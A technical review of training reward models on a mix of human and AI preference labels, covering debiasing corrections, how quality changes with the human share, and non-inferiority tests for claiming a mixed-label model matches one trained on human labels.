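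These figures are for estimating an average, but they roughly apply to training a reward model too, because each training step is based on an average over pairs. The relevant correlation is then between the steps that the human labels and the AI labels would produce. A developer can do the calculation before buying labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and an R package for estimating how many trusted labels a study needs, given the accuracy of the predictions and the cost of each kind of label.

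### Accepting some bias

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *ABC-Align* that the limit on the value of AI labels applies to every correction of this unbiased type. With n human-labeled pairs in a batch, the variance of a training step can't fall below a fixed amount divided by n, however many AI labels the developer adds. The exception is when the steps computed from human labels and from AI labels are perfectly correlated.

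This seems to conflict with a theorem in DeDPO that the model's error shrinks as the total number of pairs grows, provided the AI labeler is accurate enough. But the constants in that bound depend on the size of the targets. The bound is informative if the human share stays at 25%, because the human and total counts then grow together. If the developer adds only AI labels, the multiplier grows and the targets become more extreme.

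ABC-Align gets below the limit by leaving part of the AI's bias in place. It uses a number a between 0 and 1 to set how much of the bias to remove. The choice that minimizes the expected squared error is

a = B² / (B² + V)

where B is the size of the bias and V is the variance of the best unbiased correction. The formula has a simple reading. When the bias is as large as the standard error of the correction, the developer should remove half of it.

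With 1,000 human labels and 68% agreement, the standard error of an average is about 1.5 percentage points. The formula then removes nearly all of the bias if the judge overstates something by 31 points, but only half if the judge overstates it by 1.5 points. With 100 human labels, the standard error rises to 4.7 points, and the formula removes only 9% of a 1.5-point bias.

Nobody knows B in advance, so the method adjusts a and a second number, which plays the role of λ, during training. It splits each batch of human-labeled pairs in two to estimate how the bias affects the training step. For a reward model, this adds one backward pass per human-labeled batch. Frankel and colleagues tested the method on reward model training, DPO and reinforcement learning with scarce human labels, and report that it beat earlier methods of this type. Their largest runs used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model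 and preference pairs from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled.

Squared error may be the wrong measure for a reward model because it treats bias and noise as equally harmful, even though only the noise averages out over many batches. Frankel and colleagues also describe a variant in which the remaining bias fades during training, which seems safer if the reward model will be used for reinforcement learning.

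### An image generator with 1,250 human-labeled pairs

Pham and colleagues used DPO to train diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step, rather than training a reward model. In place of the difference between two reward scores, their loss uses how much more the generator has improved over a frozen copy at removing noise from one image than from the other. The rest of the loss is unchanged, so a developer could use a reward model's score difference there instead.

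They took 5,000 human-labeled image pairs from each of two datasets, FiFA and HPDv2. In each dataset, they kept the human labels for 1,250 pairs (25%) and had an AI label the other 3,750. The main labeler was Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, which agreed with people on about 80% of pairs. They also tried CLIP, an older model that matches images to text and agreed with people only about half the time, and self-training, where the generator supplies its own labels. They fine-tuned two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL.

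The scores below are PickScores, which come from a reward model trained on human choices between images. Higher scores are better, and the scores varied by about 0.01 across 15 test runs with different random seeds.

| Labels used | FiFA, SD 1.5 | FiFA, SDXL | HPDv2, SD 1.5 | HPDv2, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |
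| 1,250 human and 3,750 Qwen, no correction | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| The same, debiased | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.66 | 22.55 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 CLIP, debiased | 21.90 | 22.57 | 21.60 | 22.44 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 self-training, debiased | 21.84 | 22.62 | 21.65 | 22.52 |

Pham and colleagues emphasize that the debiased generators match or beat those trained on 5,000 human labels. This means little on HPDv2, because 5,000 human labels were hardly better than 1,250. The SDXL result on FiFA is more impressive, since the debiased loss recovered almost all of a 0.27 gap.

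This result is better than the theory can easily explain. At 80% agreement, with three AI labels for each human one and the fixed λ that this loss implies, 1,250 human labels should be worth about 1,500 when estimating an average, not 5,000. The CLIP results are also odd. CLIP is right half the time, so its labels should add nothing, and in three of the four columns they didn't help. But on FiFA with Stable Diffusion 1.5 they improved the score from 21.76 to 21.90, almost as much as Qwen's did. Some of the gain in that column must come from something other than the information in the AI labels.

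Pham and colleagues kept about 1,200 human-labeled pairs and raised the number of AI-labeled pairs from 3,000 to 98,000. As the theory predicts, the score without the correction peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI pairs and then fell to 21.69, while the score with the correction stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. The best practical argument for the method may be that it stops a large number of AI labels from doing harm, though it doesn't make them as good as human labels.

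In another test, the researchers replaced Qwen's labels with human labels and flipped 20% of them at random to match Qwen's error rate. The debiased loss scored 21.72, compared with 21.49 for DPO without correction and 21.66 for the best of three methods designed for noisy labels. Training on the 1,250 human labels alone still scored slightly higher, at 21.76.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, not people, judged the images. It compared SDXL images for 200 prompts. It preferred the debiased model about 57% of the time and the model trained on 5,000 human labels 27% to 31% of the time, with the rest ties. The two models had nearly identical PickScores, so Gemini's choices depended on something PickScore doesn't measure. An automatic filter selected the FiFA pairs, so their human labels are probably cleaner than a new batch from annotators would be.

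### The same correction for language models

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same loss to train language models with DPO. It adds a weight to the correction for cases where the human-labeled answers came from a different model than the AI-labeled ones. If the model that wrote the AI-labeled answers is twice as likely as the other model to write each of the two answers in a human-labeled pair, that pair's correction is multiplied by four.

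In the main experiments, the researchers made the "AI" labels by flipping 40% of a dataset's labels at random. They then restored the original labels on 20% of the pairs. In a third experiment, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters supplied the AI labels, and a much larger Qwen model stood in for people. The two models agreed on 62.4% of pairs. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model's output to a reference answer, at the less random of two settings.

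| Training labels | Summaries, 40% flipped | Dialogue, 40% flipped | Dialogue, small Qwen labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before DPO) | 47.8% | 44.0% | 48.3% |
| Mixed, no correction | 65.0% | 55.3% | 72.3% |
| Mixed, debiased | 78.8% | 67.1% | 79.1% |
| Trusted labels on every pair | 80.4% | 68.0% | 83.7% |

The correction closed most of the gap to full labeling, but the comparison didn't include a model trained only on the 20% of labels that were trusted, and such a model might have done just as well. At 60% agreement, even the best correction makes the human sample worth only about 4% more. The full-strength correction that Xia and colleagues use should make 1,000 human labels worth no more than 625 used alone. The large gain over uncorrected mixing may only mean that the flipped labels were harmful and the correction mostly cancelled their effect.

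One of their own variants also supports this. It belongs to a related method in which the language model writes new answers during training, and it adds a second estimate based only on human labels. Adding the two estimates with equal weight is the same as halving λ, apart from a change of scale. On summaries, this raised the win rate from 71.7% to 77.6%, with a small Qwen model standing in for the human annotators. As the tuning formula implies, human labels should get more weight when the AI labels are this poor.

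Statisticians call corrections of this type doubly robust, because they combine two components and give the right answer in large samples if either one is right. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate how often people would prefer a new language model's answers to those of the starting model. They combine a preference model, which could be an AI judge, with an estimate of how likely the starting model was to write each answer.

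The preference model first rates the new model's answers, and human labels on the starting model's answers then correct the rating. Suppose people preferred answer A to answer B, but the preference model gave A a 0.4 probability of being preferred, an error of 0.6. If the new model is twice as likely as the starting model to write A and half as likely to write B, the correction is ½ × (2 − 0.5) × 0.6, or 0.45. With a perfect preference model, the correction is zero on average, even if the probabilities used for the starting model are wrong. The human labels cancel the preference model's errors if those probabilities are right.

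The debiased loss of Pham and colleagues uses the probability that a pair received a human label. The developer sets that probability, so it is known exactly, which makes the loss unbiased however bad the AI labels are. Xu, Ye and colleagues instead use ratios of answer probabilities, which are harder to control because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words. If a new model makes each of 200 words 5% more likely, the ratio is about 17,000. They cap very large ratios to keep training stable, which weakens the guarantee. Their method also has to generate new answers throughout training, while the debiased loss can train a reward model on a fixed set of pairs.

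## How quality changes with the human share

In the methods described so far, the human share of training pairs ranged from about 0.05% (the 7,000 human-labeled pairs that followed WorldPM's forum votes) to 42.5% (Constitutional AI). A curve of reward model quality against the human share would show developers where further human labels stop improving the model. Several papers contain something like this curve, but their experiments differ, and the same percentage means different things in each.

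### Three ways to reach the same percentage

Suppose a developer has 1,000 human-labeled pairs and 9,000 AI-labeled ones, so the human share is 10% of all pairs. The AI agrees with people 68% of the time and its errors are random, which makes one AI label worth about 0.13 of a human label. The developer can double the human share in three ways:

| Change | Human labels | AI labels | Human share of all pairs | Worth in human labels |
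|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% | 2,170 |
| Swap 1,000 AI labels for human ones | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% | 3,040 |
| Discard 5,000 AI labels | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% | 1,520 |
| Buy 1,250 more human labels | 2,250 | 9,000 | 20% | 3,420 |

The best of these sets is worth more than twice as much as the worst, and discarding AI labels leaves the developer worse off.

A swap experiment replaces AI labels with human labels while keeping the number of pairs fixed. It is the only design that ranges from a model trained entirely on AI labels to one trained entirely on human labels, so only it measures what a developer loses by not having people label everything. Xu and colleagues ran a full version. Xia and colleagues and Pham and colleagues each tested one mixed share against full human labeling. Because the number and share of human labels rise together, a swap experiment can't show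 which of the two matters.

Other experiments keep the set of human labels fixed and add cheap ones. Hauptvogel and colleagues added rule-based labels, and Driss and colleagues added 110,000 Gemini labels to 45,000 human ones. The results show whether cheap labels help when there is no money left for human labels, and at what point they start to hurt.

A developer can also keep the set of cheap labels constant and add human ones, as WorldPM does by fine-tuning the same pretrained model on larger and larger sets. This shows how much each added batch of human labels improves the model, although some of the gain comes simply from having more data.

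Mixing up these designs can lead developers to collect too few human labels. Pham and colleagues kept about 1,200 human-labeled image pairs and raised the number of AI-labeled pairs from 3,000 to 98,000. The human share of all pairs fell from 29% to 1.2%, but the score with their debiased loss hardly changed. A developer who concluded that 1.2% is enough and applied that share to the original total of 4,200 pairs would have only 50 human labels.

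### What random replacement can achieve

If a fraction q of the AI labels are right and people correctly relabel a random fraction h of all pairs, the fraction of right labels becomes

q + h(1 − q)

because a human label only helps where the AI was wrong. GPT-4o started at 74.7% on the HH-RLHF dialogue comparisons used by Xu and colleagues. Replacing a random 6% of its labels raises label accuracy by 0.06 × 0.253, or 1.5 points, to 76.2%. The formula describes a straight line, so each further 6% adds another 1.5 points. Raising label accuracy to 89.6%, the accuracy that Xu and colleagues' reward model reached with 6%, would take human labels on 59% of the pairs.

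Their random baseline roughly matched the formula. Based on the reported returns, it gained about 0.9 points on HH-RLHF and 1.7 on TL;DR, the set of summary comparisons, for which the formula also gives 1.5. A curve that rises steeply at small human shares therefore needs another explanation.

The gain from human labels depends partly on which examples they cover. If every human label replaces a wrong AI label, human labels on 6% of the examples remove 6 percentage points of label error, about four times as much as the same number placed at random. In this case, label accuracy rises in a straight line to 100% at a human share of 25.3%, when no AI mistakes are left, and stays there. No real method targets mistakes this well.

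Repeating the human labels or giving them more weight also helps. If people label a random 6% of the pairs, counting each of their labels four times instead of once raises the fraction of the training weight on correct labels from 76.2% to 79.8%, without correcting any more labels.

The reward model can also learn from corrected pairs how to judge others, which must account for much of Xu and colleagues' result. Even if every human label had corrected an error, labeling 6% of the dataset would have left only 80.7% of the labels right, so about nine points of the rise to 89.6% must come from pairs that no human labeled. The original labels on those pairs were easy to predict, because Xu and colleagues had already flipped the ones that a reward model disagreed with.

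### Where the curves flatten

Few papers seem to vary the human share on purpose. Xu and colleagues give the most detailed curve. They started with labels from GPT-4o mini and added human labels in rounds, and the table shows the accuracy on held-out pairs. The shares are fractions of the quarter of each dataset that they used for the rounds, so the shares of the full dataset are a quarter as large.

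| Human share of the quarter | HH-RLHF, random replacement (formula) | HH-RLHF, targeted labels only | HH-RLHF, full method | TL;DR, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| 4% | 76.0% | 75.1% | 79.9% | 78.1% |
| 8% | 77.0% | 76.0% | 82.7% | 80.7% |
| 12% | 78.0% | 75.3% | 84.7% | 82.5% |
| 16% | 79.0% | 75.0% | 87.6% | 83.3% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 75.8% | 87.7% | 83.7% |

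The full method's curves level off. On HH-RLHF, the first 1,600 or so human labels added 4.9 points and the last 1,600 added 0.1. The settings may explain part of this, because these runs left out the same large proportion of doubtful AI labels in every round instead of lowering that proportion over time. There is no curve for targeted labels without repetition or filtering.

Collecting human labels over several rounds gave up to 4.2 points more accuracy than collecting the same number at once, because the uncertain pairs change with each new reward model. Using more than about two batches made no clear difference.

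The size of the AI-labeled set also mattered. With the same number of human labels, running the method on half or a quarter of the dataset gave better accuracy than using all of it, but an eighth was too little. About 9,700 human labels would be 6% of the full HH-RLHF set, 12% of half, 24% of a quarter and 48% of an eighth. Accuracy therefore rose and then fell as the human share increased.

Adding cheap labels to a fixed set often produces a peak in quality as well. In Hauptvogel and colleagues' experiments, original labels made up 5% of the training pairs in the best mixture for MT-Bench, 58% for the smallest HH-RLHF set, and 100% for the largest HH-RLHF set, where adding no rule labels worked best. Some of these peaks are probably luck, but a range from 5% to 100% is hard to explain by chance alone.

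The point where cheap labels begin to hurt is unpredictable. On one version of the GPT-4-labeled UltraFeedback data, adding any number of rule labels to 968 original labels helped, but adding more than about 1,500 to a set of about 4,800 reduced accuracy. The pattern reversed on another version, which was built from the same GPT-4 ratings but chose the pairs differently. With 1,146 original labels, rule labels stopped helping after about 530 had been added, while with 5,726 the limit was about 2,670.

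Test accuracy can also hide changes in what the reward model has learned. *Aligning to Illusions* started with clean HH-RLHF labels and swapped a growing share of them at random. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.39 with half of them swapped. Swapping half leaves no information about preferences, and the reward model relied on length instead. A developer who lowers the human share should therefore track length bias as well as accuracy.

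### The cases side by side

In the table below, an all-human model is one trained on human labels for every pair, and a plus sign means the mixed-label model did better.

| Case | Human labels | Other labels | Human share | Choice of human pairs | Measure | Gap to the all-human model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | 135,296 | 182,831 from an AI | 42.5% of all pairs, 0% of harmlessness pairs | By subject | Crowdworkers' choices | Less harmful at equal helpfulness, but with a different labeling standard |
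| WorldPM, then HelpSteer2 | About 7,000 | About 15 million forum votes | 0.05% of all pairs | An existing dataset | Accuracy on human choices | Not measured |
| Hauptvogel and colleagues, HH-RLHF | 1,448 to 14,472 | Rule labels for some or all of the rest | 1% to 10% of the dataset | A slice of the dataset | F1 on held-out pairs | Not measured |
| He and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | About 10,000, plus about 34,000 labels from GPT-4 and votes | The reward model's own | About 3% of the last round's pairs | Probably at random | RewardBench | −2.0 points, but mostly GPT-4 labels on both sides |
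| Xu and colleagues, HH-RLHF | About 9,700 | GPT-4o and a reward model | 6% of the dataset, 24% of the quarter | Lowest-ranked pairs | AI judge's win rate | +2.4 points |
| Xu and colleagues, TL;DR | About 6,500 | GPT-4o and a reward model | 7% of the dataset, 28% of the quarter | Lowest-ranked pairs | AI judge's win rate | +2.1 points |
| Ghosh and colleagues, robotics | 1,000 | A vision-language model | 3% of the full label budget | At random among uncertain pairs | Robot task performance | Equal to 2,000 human labels alone |
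| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Probably about 100,000 | About 26 million curated by AI | About 0.4% of all pairs | Objective pairs first | Public benchmarks | Not measured |
| Driss and colleagues | 45,000 | 110,000 from Gemini | 29% of all pairs | At random | Loss on expert votes | Not measured at equal size |
| Pham and colleagues | 1,250 | 3,750 from Qwen | 25% of all pairs | At random | PickScore | −0.01 to +0.05 |
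| Xia and colleagues | One pair in five | Original labels, 40% of them flipped | 20% of all pairs | At random | Win rate | −0.9 to −2.8 points |

Forum votes also come from people, so WorldPM's 0.05% counts only the labels that people gave for the purpose of training a reward model.

The largest gap in the last row comes from an experiment on writing positive film reviews. With Xia and colleagues' correction, the language model's reviews beat those of its starting version 93.3% of the time, compared with 83.9% for uncorrected mixing and 96.1% for trusted labels on every pair. The trusted labels came from GPT-4o mini, and a sentiment classifier determined which review won.

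Almost all the small gaps come from comparisons that favor the mixed-label model or barely test it. Xu and colleagues used human labels that a reward model had cleaned. Xia and colleagues simulated the AI's errors with random flips, which are easier to correct than a real AI judge's systematic errors. In one of Pham and colleagues' two datasets, quadrupling the human labels hardly changed the score, so almost any mixture would have matched full labeling. The gaps can't be treated as points on a single curve because the measures, the tasks and the meaning of "human label" differ from row to row.

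Many shares also seem to come from convention. Xia and colleagues relabeled 20% of their pairs. In an example from *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a weaker model trains on 34,000 human-labeled pairs, or 20% of HH-RLHF, then labels the rest for a stronger model. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains reward models that write out their judgments, and it has human-derived written critiques for 12,000 of its 60,000 pairs, again 20%. All 60,000 pairs have preference labels, so 20% isn't the human share of those labels. Its mixture follows the design of an earlier project.

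### When cheap labels reduce the need for expert ones

The results so far depend on particular datasets. Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, later published at ICML 2025, ask when a large set of cheap labels is guaranteed to reduce the number of expert labels needed. They call the cheap labels a proxy. Their theory concerns the language model trained on the preferences, which gives each prompt a distribution over possible answers. One such model would follow the expert's preferences perfectly and another the proxy's. The guarantee requires four conditions:

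1. The expert's model answers two prompts in the same way exactly when the proxy's model does.
2. Every distribution of answers that the expert's model gives to some prompt is one that the proxy's model gives to some prompt, though perhaps a different one.
3. A short list of D numbers is enough to describe any of the proxy's distributions, and small changes in the numbers correspond to small changes in the answers.
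4. If the proxy's model answers two prompts in similar ways, the expert's model doesn't answer them in very different ways.

Zhu and colleagues use medical advice as an example. Student doctors supply many cheap preferences, and an experienced doctor supplies a few. Two patients describe their morning headaches in different words, but both the student and the experienced doctor see that the cases are alike, which fits the first condition. The student sorts the patients correctly but gives them the wrong advice, putting the headaches down to stress and recommending painkillers. The experienced doctor knows that a headache after lying down can be serious and orders a blood test. The student would order a blood test for some other patient, which fits the second condition.

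Crowd workers without medical training don't meet the conditions. They may not notice that the time of day matters, so they would treat a morning headache like any other. In that case, no small adjustment can turn their advice into the expert's, because it would have to give different answers to cases that the crowd workers can't tell apart.

When the conditions hold, the expert's model is the proxy's model with a small adapter inserted in the middle. The developer first uses the cheap labels to train the model to turn a prompt into D numbers and those numbers into answers. The developer then freezes these parts and uses the expert labels to train only the adapter, which changes one list of numbers into another. In the medical example, the adapter would learn to move "morning headache" from the numbers for painkillers to those for a blood test.

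This reduces the number of expert labels that the theory requires from roughly (C/ε)^D′ to roughly (C/ε)^D, where ε is the error the developer will accept, C stands for several constants, and D′ is the length of the list of numbers that a general-purpose model uses to represent a prompt. D′ is usually much larger than D. If C/ε is 10, D is 3 and D′ is 6, the requirement falls from about a million labels to about a thousand.

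Both numbers in the comparison are sufficient amounts of data, so the proof doesn't show that a developer without cheap labels needs a million expert ones. The proof also assumes that the first stage has learned its parts perfectly, and the 2024 version of the paper contains no experiments.

An AI judge that always favors long answers probably fails the conditions, even if it understands every question. Suppose the expert's model answers a medical question concisely and the judge's model answers it at length. The second condition then holds only if some other prompt gets the same concise answer from the judge's model. Adding "answer briefly" to the question might work. But the expert's model would answer the same way with or without that instruction, and the judge's model would not, which breaks the first condition. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the AI labels may still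 help in practice, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Why no percentage carries over

The AI's accuracy depends on the task and on how the developer asks for labels. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) reports how often Meta's Llama 3.1 405B agreed with human labels on about 1,000 test pairs from each of three tasks, both when it scored the answers and when it chose between them. The last two columns use the calculation above to show what share of all pairs humans would have to label to raise label accuracy to 90%, if those pairs were chosen at random or targeted perfectly.

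| Task and method | Agreement with people | Human share needed, random | Human share needed, perfect targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, scoring | 81.6% | 46% | 8% |
| Summaries, scoring | 79.3% | 52% | 11% |
| Helpfulness, scoring | 74.3% | 61% | 16% |
| Summaries, choosing | 72.8% | 63% | 17% |
| Helpfulness, choosing | 68.1% | 69% | 22% |
| Harmlessness, choosing | 60.3% | 75% | 30% |

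Harmlessness needs the smallest human share with one selection method and the largest with the other, even though the labeler and the task are the same. The choice of method changes the required share by a factor of 2.5 to 5.5.

Whether the errors are random or systematic matters as much. Random mistakes may need no human labels to correct, but correcting the preference for long answers in the earlier pooling example took a human share of about 39% on the affected pairs.

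Dataset size moves the percentage without changing the work. Xia and colleagues prove a limit on how far their corrected model can fall short of the best one. If the same model wrote all the answers, the limit is proportional to

√(1/N) + √(ν/n)

where N is the number of AI labels, n the number of human labels and ν the rate at which the AI and people disagree. The number of human labels needed to keep the second term at a given size is proportional to ν and doesn't depend on N. The two terms are equal when n is ν times N. At 25% disagreement, that means one human label for every four AI labels, or 20% of all labels, and at 5% disagreement it means just under 5%. These figures are rough, because the theorem leaves out constants that may differ between the terms.

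Suppose a developer has 1,000 human labels and 4,000 AI labels, and AI and human labels disagree 25% of the time. Adding a million AI labels would cut the human share from 20% to 0.1% and lower the limit on the model's shortfall by almost half. Buying 3,000 more human labels instead would raise the human share to 50% but lower the limit by only a quarter.

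## Testing whether a mixed-label reward model matches a human-trained one

Many of the gaps in the comparison of cases are only a point or two, and some of the papers claim a match with full human labeling. A mixed-label reward model reaches parity if it performs as well as one trained only on human labels, on a stated measure and within a margin that the developer sets before the test. Few of the papers state a margin, and whether a model reaches parity can depend on the measure.

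### Measures of parity

| Measure | The two reward models are at parity if | What a match can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out human pairs | They pick the human-preferred answer equally often | Errors of different kinds |
| Test loss | They give the human choices equal probability on average | A worse ordering, offset by better-scaled scores |
| Benchmark score | Their averages across the benchmark's categories are equal | A weak category, offset by a strong one |
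| Win rate | People like the resulting answers equally well, after best-of-N sampling or training | Flaws that appear only with more optimization |
| Ranking of language models | Their rankings match the human ranking equally well | Errors on single answers that cancel out in each model's average |
| Behavior under strong optimization | True quality stays equal as N or the amount of training grows | Flaws beyond the strength tested |

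Two reward models can easily have the same accuracy but different losses. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.69, one reward model scores A ahead by 0.8, and another scores it ahead by 2.4. Both rank the pair correctly, but the first has an average loss of 0.62 and the second 0.83, worse than the 0.69 from giving each answer a 50% chance.

The difference between random and systematic error can also be hard to detect until optimization is strong. Suppose one reward model scores an answer as its true quality plus half of a random error, and another scores it as its true quality plus half of its length. If quality, random error and length are independent and have the same variance, each score has a correlation of 0.89 with quality, and both models order 85% of random pairs correctly. In best-of-16 sampling, both pick answers about 1.6 standard deviations better than average, but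 the second model's picks are also 0.8 standard deviations longer. In reinforcement learning, the language model can keep increasing its reward from the second model by writing longer answers, whereas it has no consistent way to exploit the first model's random error.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that scored almost the same on benchmarks but gave different results when used for training. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which both write out their reasoning before choosing an answer, scored 74.7% and 74.1% on one benchmark, 88.5% and 87.9% on a second, and 65.1% and 65.2% on a third. The researchers then used each one to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the copy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

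They attribute this to correct choices made for bad reasons, such as preferring a comforting reply because it uses bullet points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro compared the models' reasoning with reference explanations. Among RRM-32B's correct choices, the reasoning failed to match in 37% to 62% of cases, depending on the benchmark, against 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B. The researchers also trained reward models to match the reference explanations as well as the labels, and they report consistent gains in the language models trained against those reward models. One weakness is that Gemini both wrote the reference explanations and graded the matches, although the researchers checked its grading against human annotators. A reward model that outputs only a score gives no reasons to inspect, so the developer has to train a model against it to find out whether it has this problem.

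### Whether benchmark scores predict the trained model

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few tests that ends with human votes. Nine reward models each scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers turned each model's scores into a set of preference pairs and used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 blind votes. The original model had a rating of 1178 and the nine copies had ratings between 1172 and 1216. Four of the copies rated no higher than the original.

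Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted these ratings better than any other measure. A reward model's ability to reproduce the human ranking of 20 language models had almost no value for predicting them. The ranking correlations that Driss and colleagues improved by weighting are therefore weak evidence about how their reward models would perform in training.

A reward model's score in its weakest category also predicted the ratings better than its average score did, perhaps because a language model in training can exploit any weakness. The correlation between accuracy and the ratings peaked at 0.80, when Frick and colleagues used scores near the bottom of each model's range. With only nine reward models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.3 to 0.96, so a larger experiment could rank the measures differently.

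*RewardBench 2* covers many more reward models but uses automatic tests instead of votes. Across 113 reward models, its scores correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling, but much more weakly with performance after reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a language model with each of 17 reward models, and those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark gave similarly good results. Some of the highest scorers barely improved the language model because they started from a different version of Llama. Results were also worse when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning. A developer testing for parity should therefore build both reward models from the same starting model and try them on the language model they are meant to train.

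Part of the problem is that accuracy counts every error equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyzes a simplified language model and finds that training hardly changes if the reward model misjudges an answer that the language model almost never writes. The same is usually true if the reward model misjudges an answer but still scores it below the language model's current average. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help, because training otherwise tends to settle on mediocre answers that the language model already writes often. Scoring a common bad answer too high, however, harms training. The researchers adjusted accuracy to account for these differences, and the adjusted versions usually predicted the trained model's performance better, though the correlation was still sometimes weak.

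*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, also found that a higher RewardBench score didn't always lead to a better language model. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to reward longer and longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. A developer can easily watch for this by plotting answer length alongside the reward.

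### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

An ordinary significance test assumes that the two reward models are equally good and looks for evidence against that assumption. A small test set rarely contains enough evidence to reject it, so the smaller the test set, the easier it is to report "no significant difference".

Suppose the two reward models choose different answers on 15% of pairs, and the test set has 547 pairs, the size of the expert-vote set that Driss and colleagues used. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.15/547), or 1.7 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 3 points. If the mixed-label model scores 2 points lower, the difference isn't statistically significant, but a true loss of 5 points would also fit the data.

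A non-inferiority test reverses the starting assumption. The developer assumes that the mixed-label model is worse by at least the margin, and claims parity only if the data rule this out:

1. Choose the margin, say 1 point of accuracy, before seeing any results.
2. For each test pair, record +1 if only the mixed-label model is right, −1 if only the human-trained model is right, and 0 otherwise. The average, d, is the difference in accuracy.
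3. Compute the standard error s of that average.
4. Claim parity if d − 1.645s is above −1 point.

The factor 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly claiming parity to 5%. For a mixed-label model that is exactly as good as the other to have an 80% chance of passing, the test needs

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.15 / 0.01² ≈ 9,300 pairs

With a 3-point margin, the test needs about 1,000 pairs. With a 1-point margin, it needs about 37,000 if the mixed-label model is actually half a point worse.

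The developer can run both reward models on 9,300 unlabeled pairs and have people label only the 1,400 or so on which the models choose different answers. Every other pair counts as 0 in the difference in accuracy, whichever answer people prefer. This method gives the difference in accuracy but not the accuracy of either model, and it can't replace a test of the loss.

The calculation covers one trained copy of each reward model. If accuracy varies by half a point from one training run to the next, the difference between two single runs varies by 0.7 points from this alone. We then can't establish that a recipe loses less than 1 point, however many test pairs we use. Training each model five times would reduce this variation to about 0.3 points.

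Win rates require similar sample sizes. Showing that one language model wins at least 48% of direct comparisons with another, when the true figure is 50%, takes about 3,900 comparisons. Lee and colleagues' comparison on summaries holds up fairly well by this standard. Their AI-label model won 50% of comparisons on about 2,000 items, which puts the lower confidence limit on its win rate at roughly 48%. The evidence for their mixed-label model is weaker. It fell short by 3 points, and although the difference wasn't significant, that doesn't establish parity.

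### How human disagreement limits the test

Human annotators often disagree about which answer is better, so even a perfect reward model can't match all their labels. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on 20 datasets with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Alpha was 0.28 on MultiPref, a set of human preferences between language-model answers, and between 0.01 and 0.12 on four preference sets for generated images, video and speech.

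For choices between two equally common options, an alpha of 0.28 means that two people agree on 64% of pairs. The highest accuracy that a reward model can reach then depends on how the disagreement is spread:

- If people are unanimous on 28% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, the limit is 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.5, or 64%.
- If every pair is equally contentious, 76% of people prefer the more popular answer, and the limit is 76%.

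An accuracy of 70% could therefore be close to the best possible. The benchmark of Arena votes that Frick and colleagues released shows signs of such a limit. In tests by Lai and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 60.4% on it, and Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69.8%. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored only 62.7%.

Disagreement among human labelers also makes it easier to claim that two reward models match. Suppose 76% of people prefer the more popular answer in each pair. A reward model that picks the popular answer 1.9 percentage points less often than another will then score only 1 point lower on individual votes, so a real loss can fall within the margin for calling the models equal. Taking the majority of three votes per pair raises the 76% to 86% and the measured gap to 1.4 points.

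### When AI labels the test or judges the result

AI-made test labels tend to favor reward models trained on AI labels. Suppose an AI mislabeled 5% of the test pairs, and the mixed-label model learned the same mistakes while the human-trained model did not. If the two models perform equally on the remaining pairs, the mixed-label model is actually 5 percentage points less accurate, but it will score 5 points higher on the test.

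RLTHF's test labels had this weakness because a reward model had altered them. It also affects public benchmarks. In *RewardBench 2*, two language models labeled the accuracy of answers in the factuality category, and the researchers kept an answer only if both labels agreed. They spot-checked the results, but a false claim that both models labeled accurate would remain in the benchmark as a correct answer. The factuality category has 475 of the 1,865 prompts and counts for a sixth of the average score.

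AI judges cause the same difficulty when they compare the trained language models, as Claude did for RLTHF. Researchers can check whether an AI judge is a fair substitute for a person, and Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a way to do it:

1. At least three people and the AI label the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether the AI or that person agrees better with the others.
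3. A significance test determines whether the AI does at least as well as that person, with a small allowance because AI labels are cheaper.
4. The researcher repeats this for every person. The AI passes if it does well enough against at least half of them.

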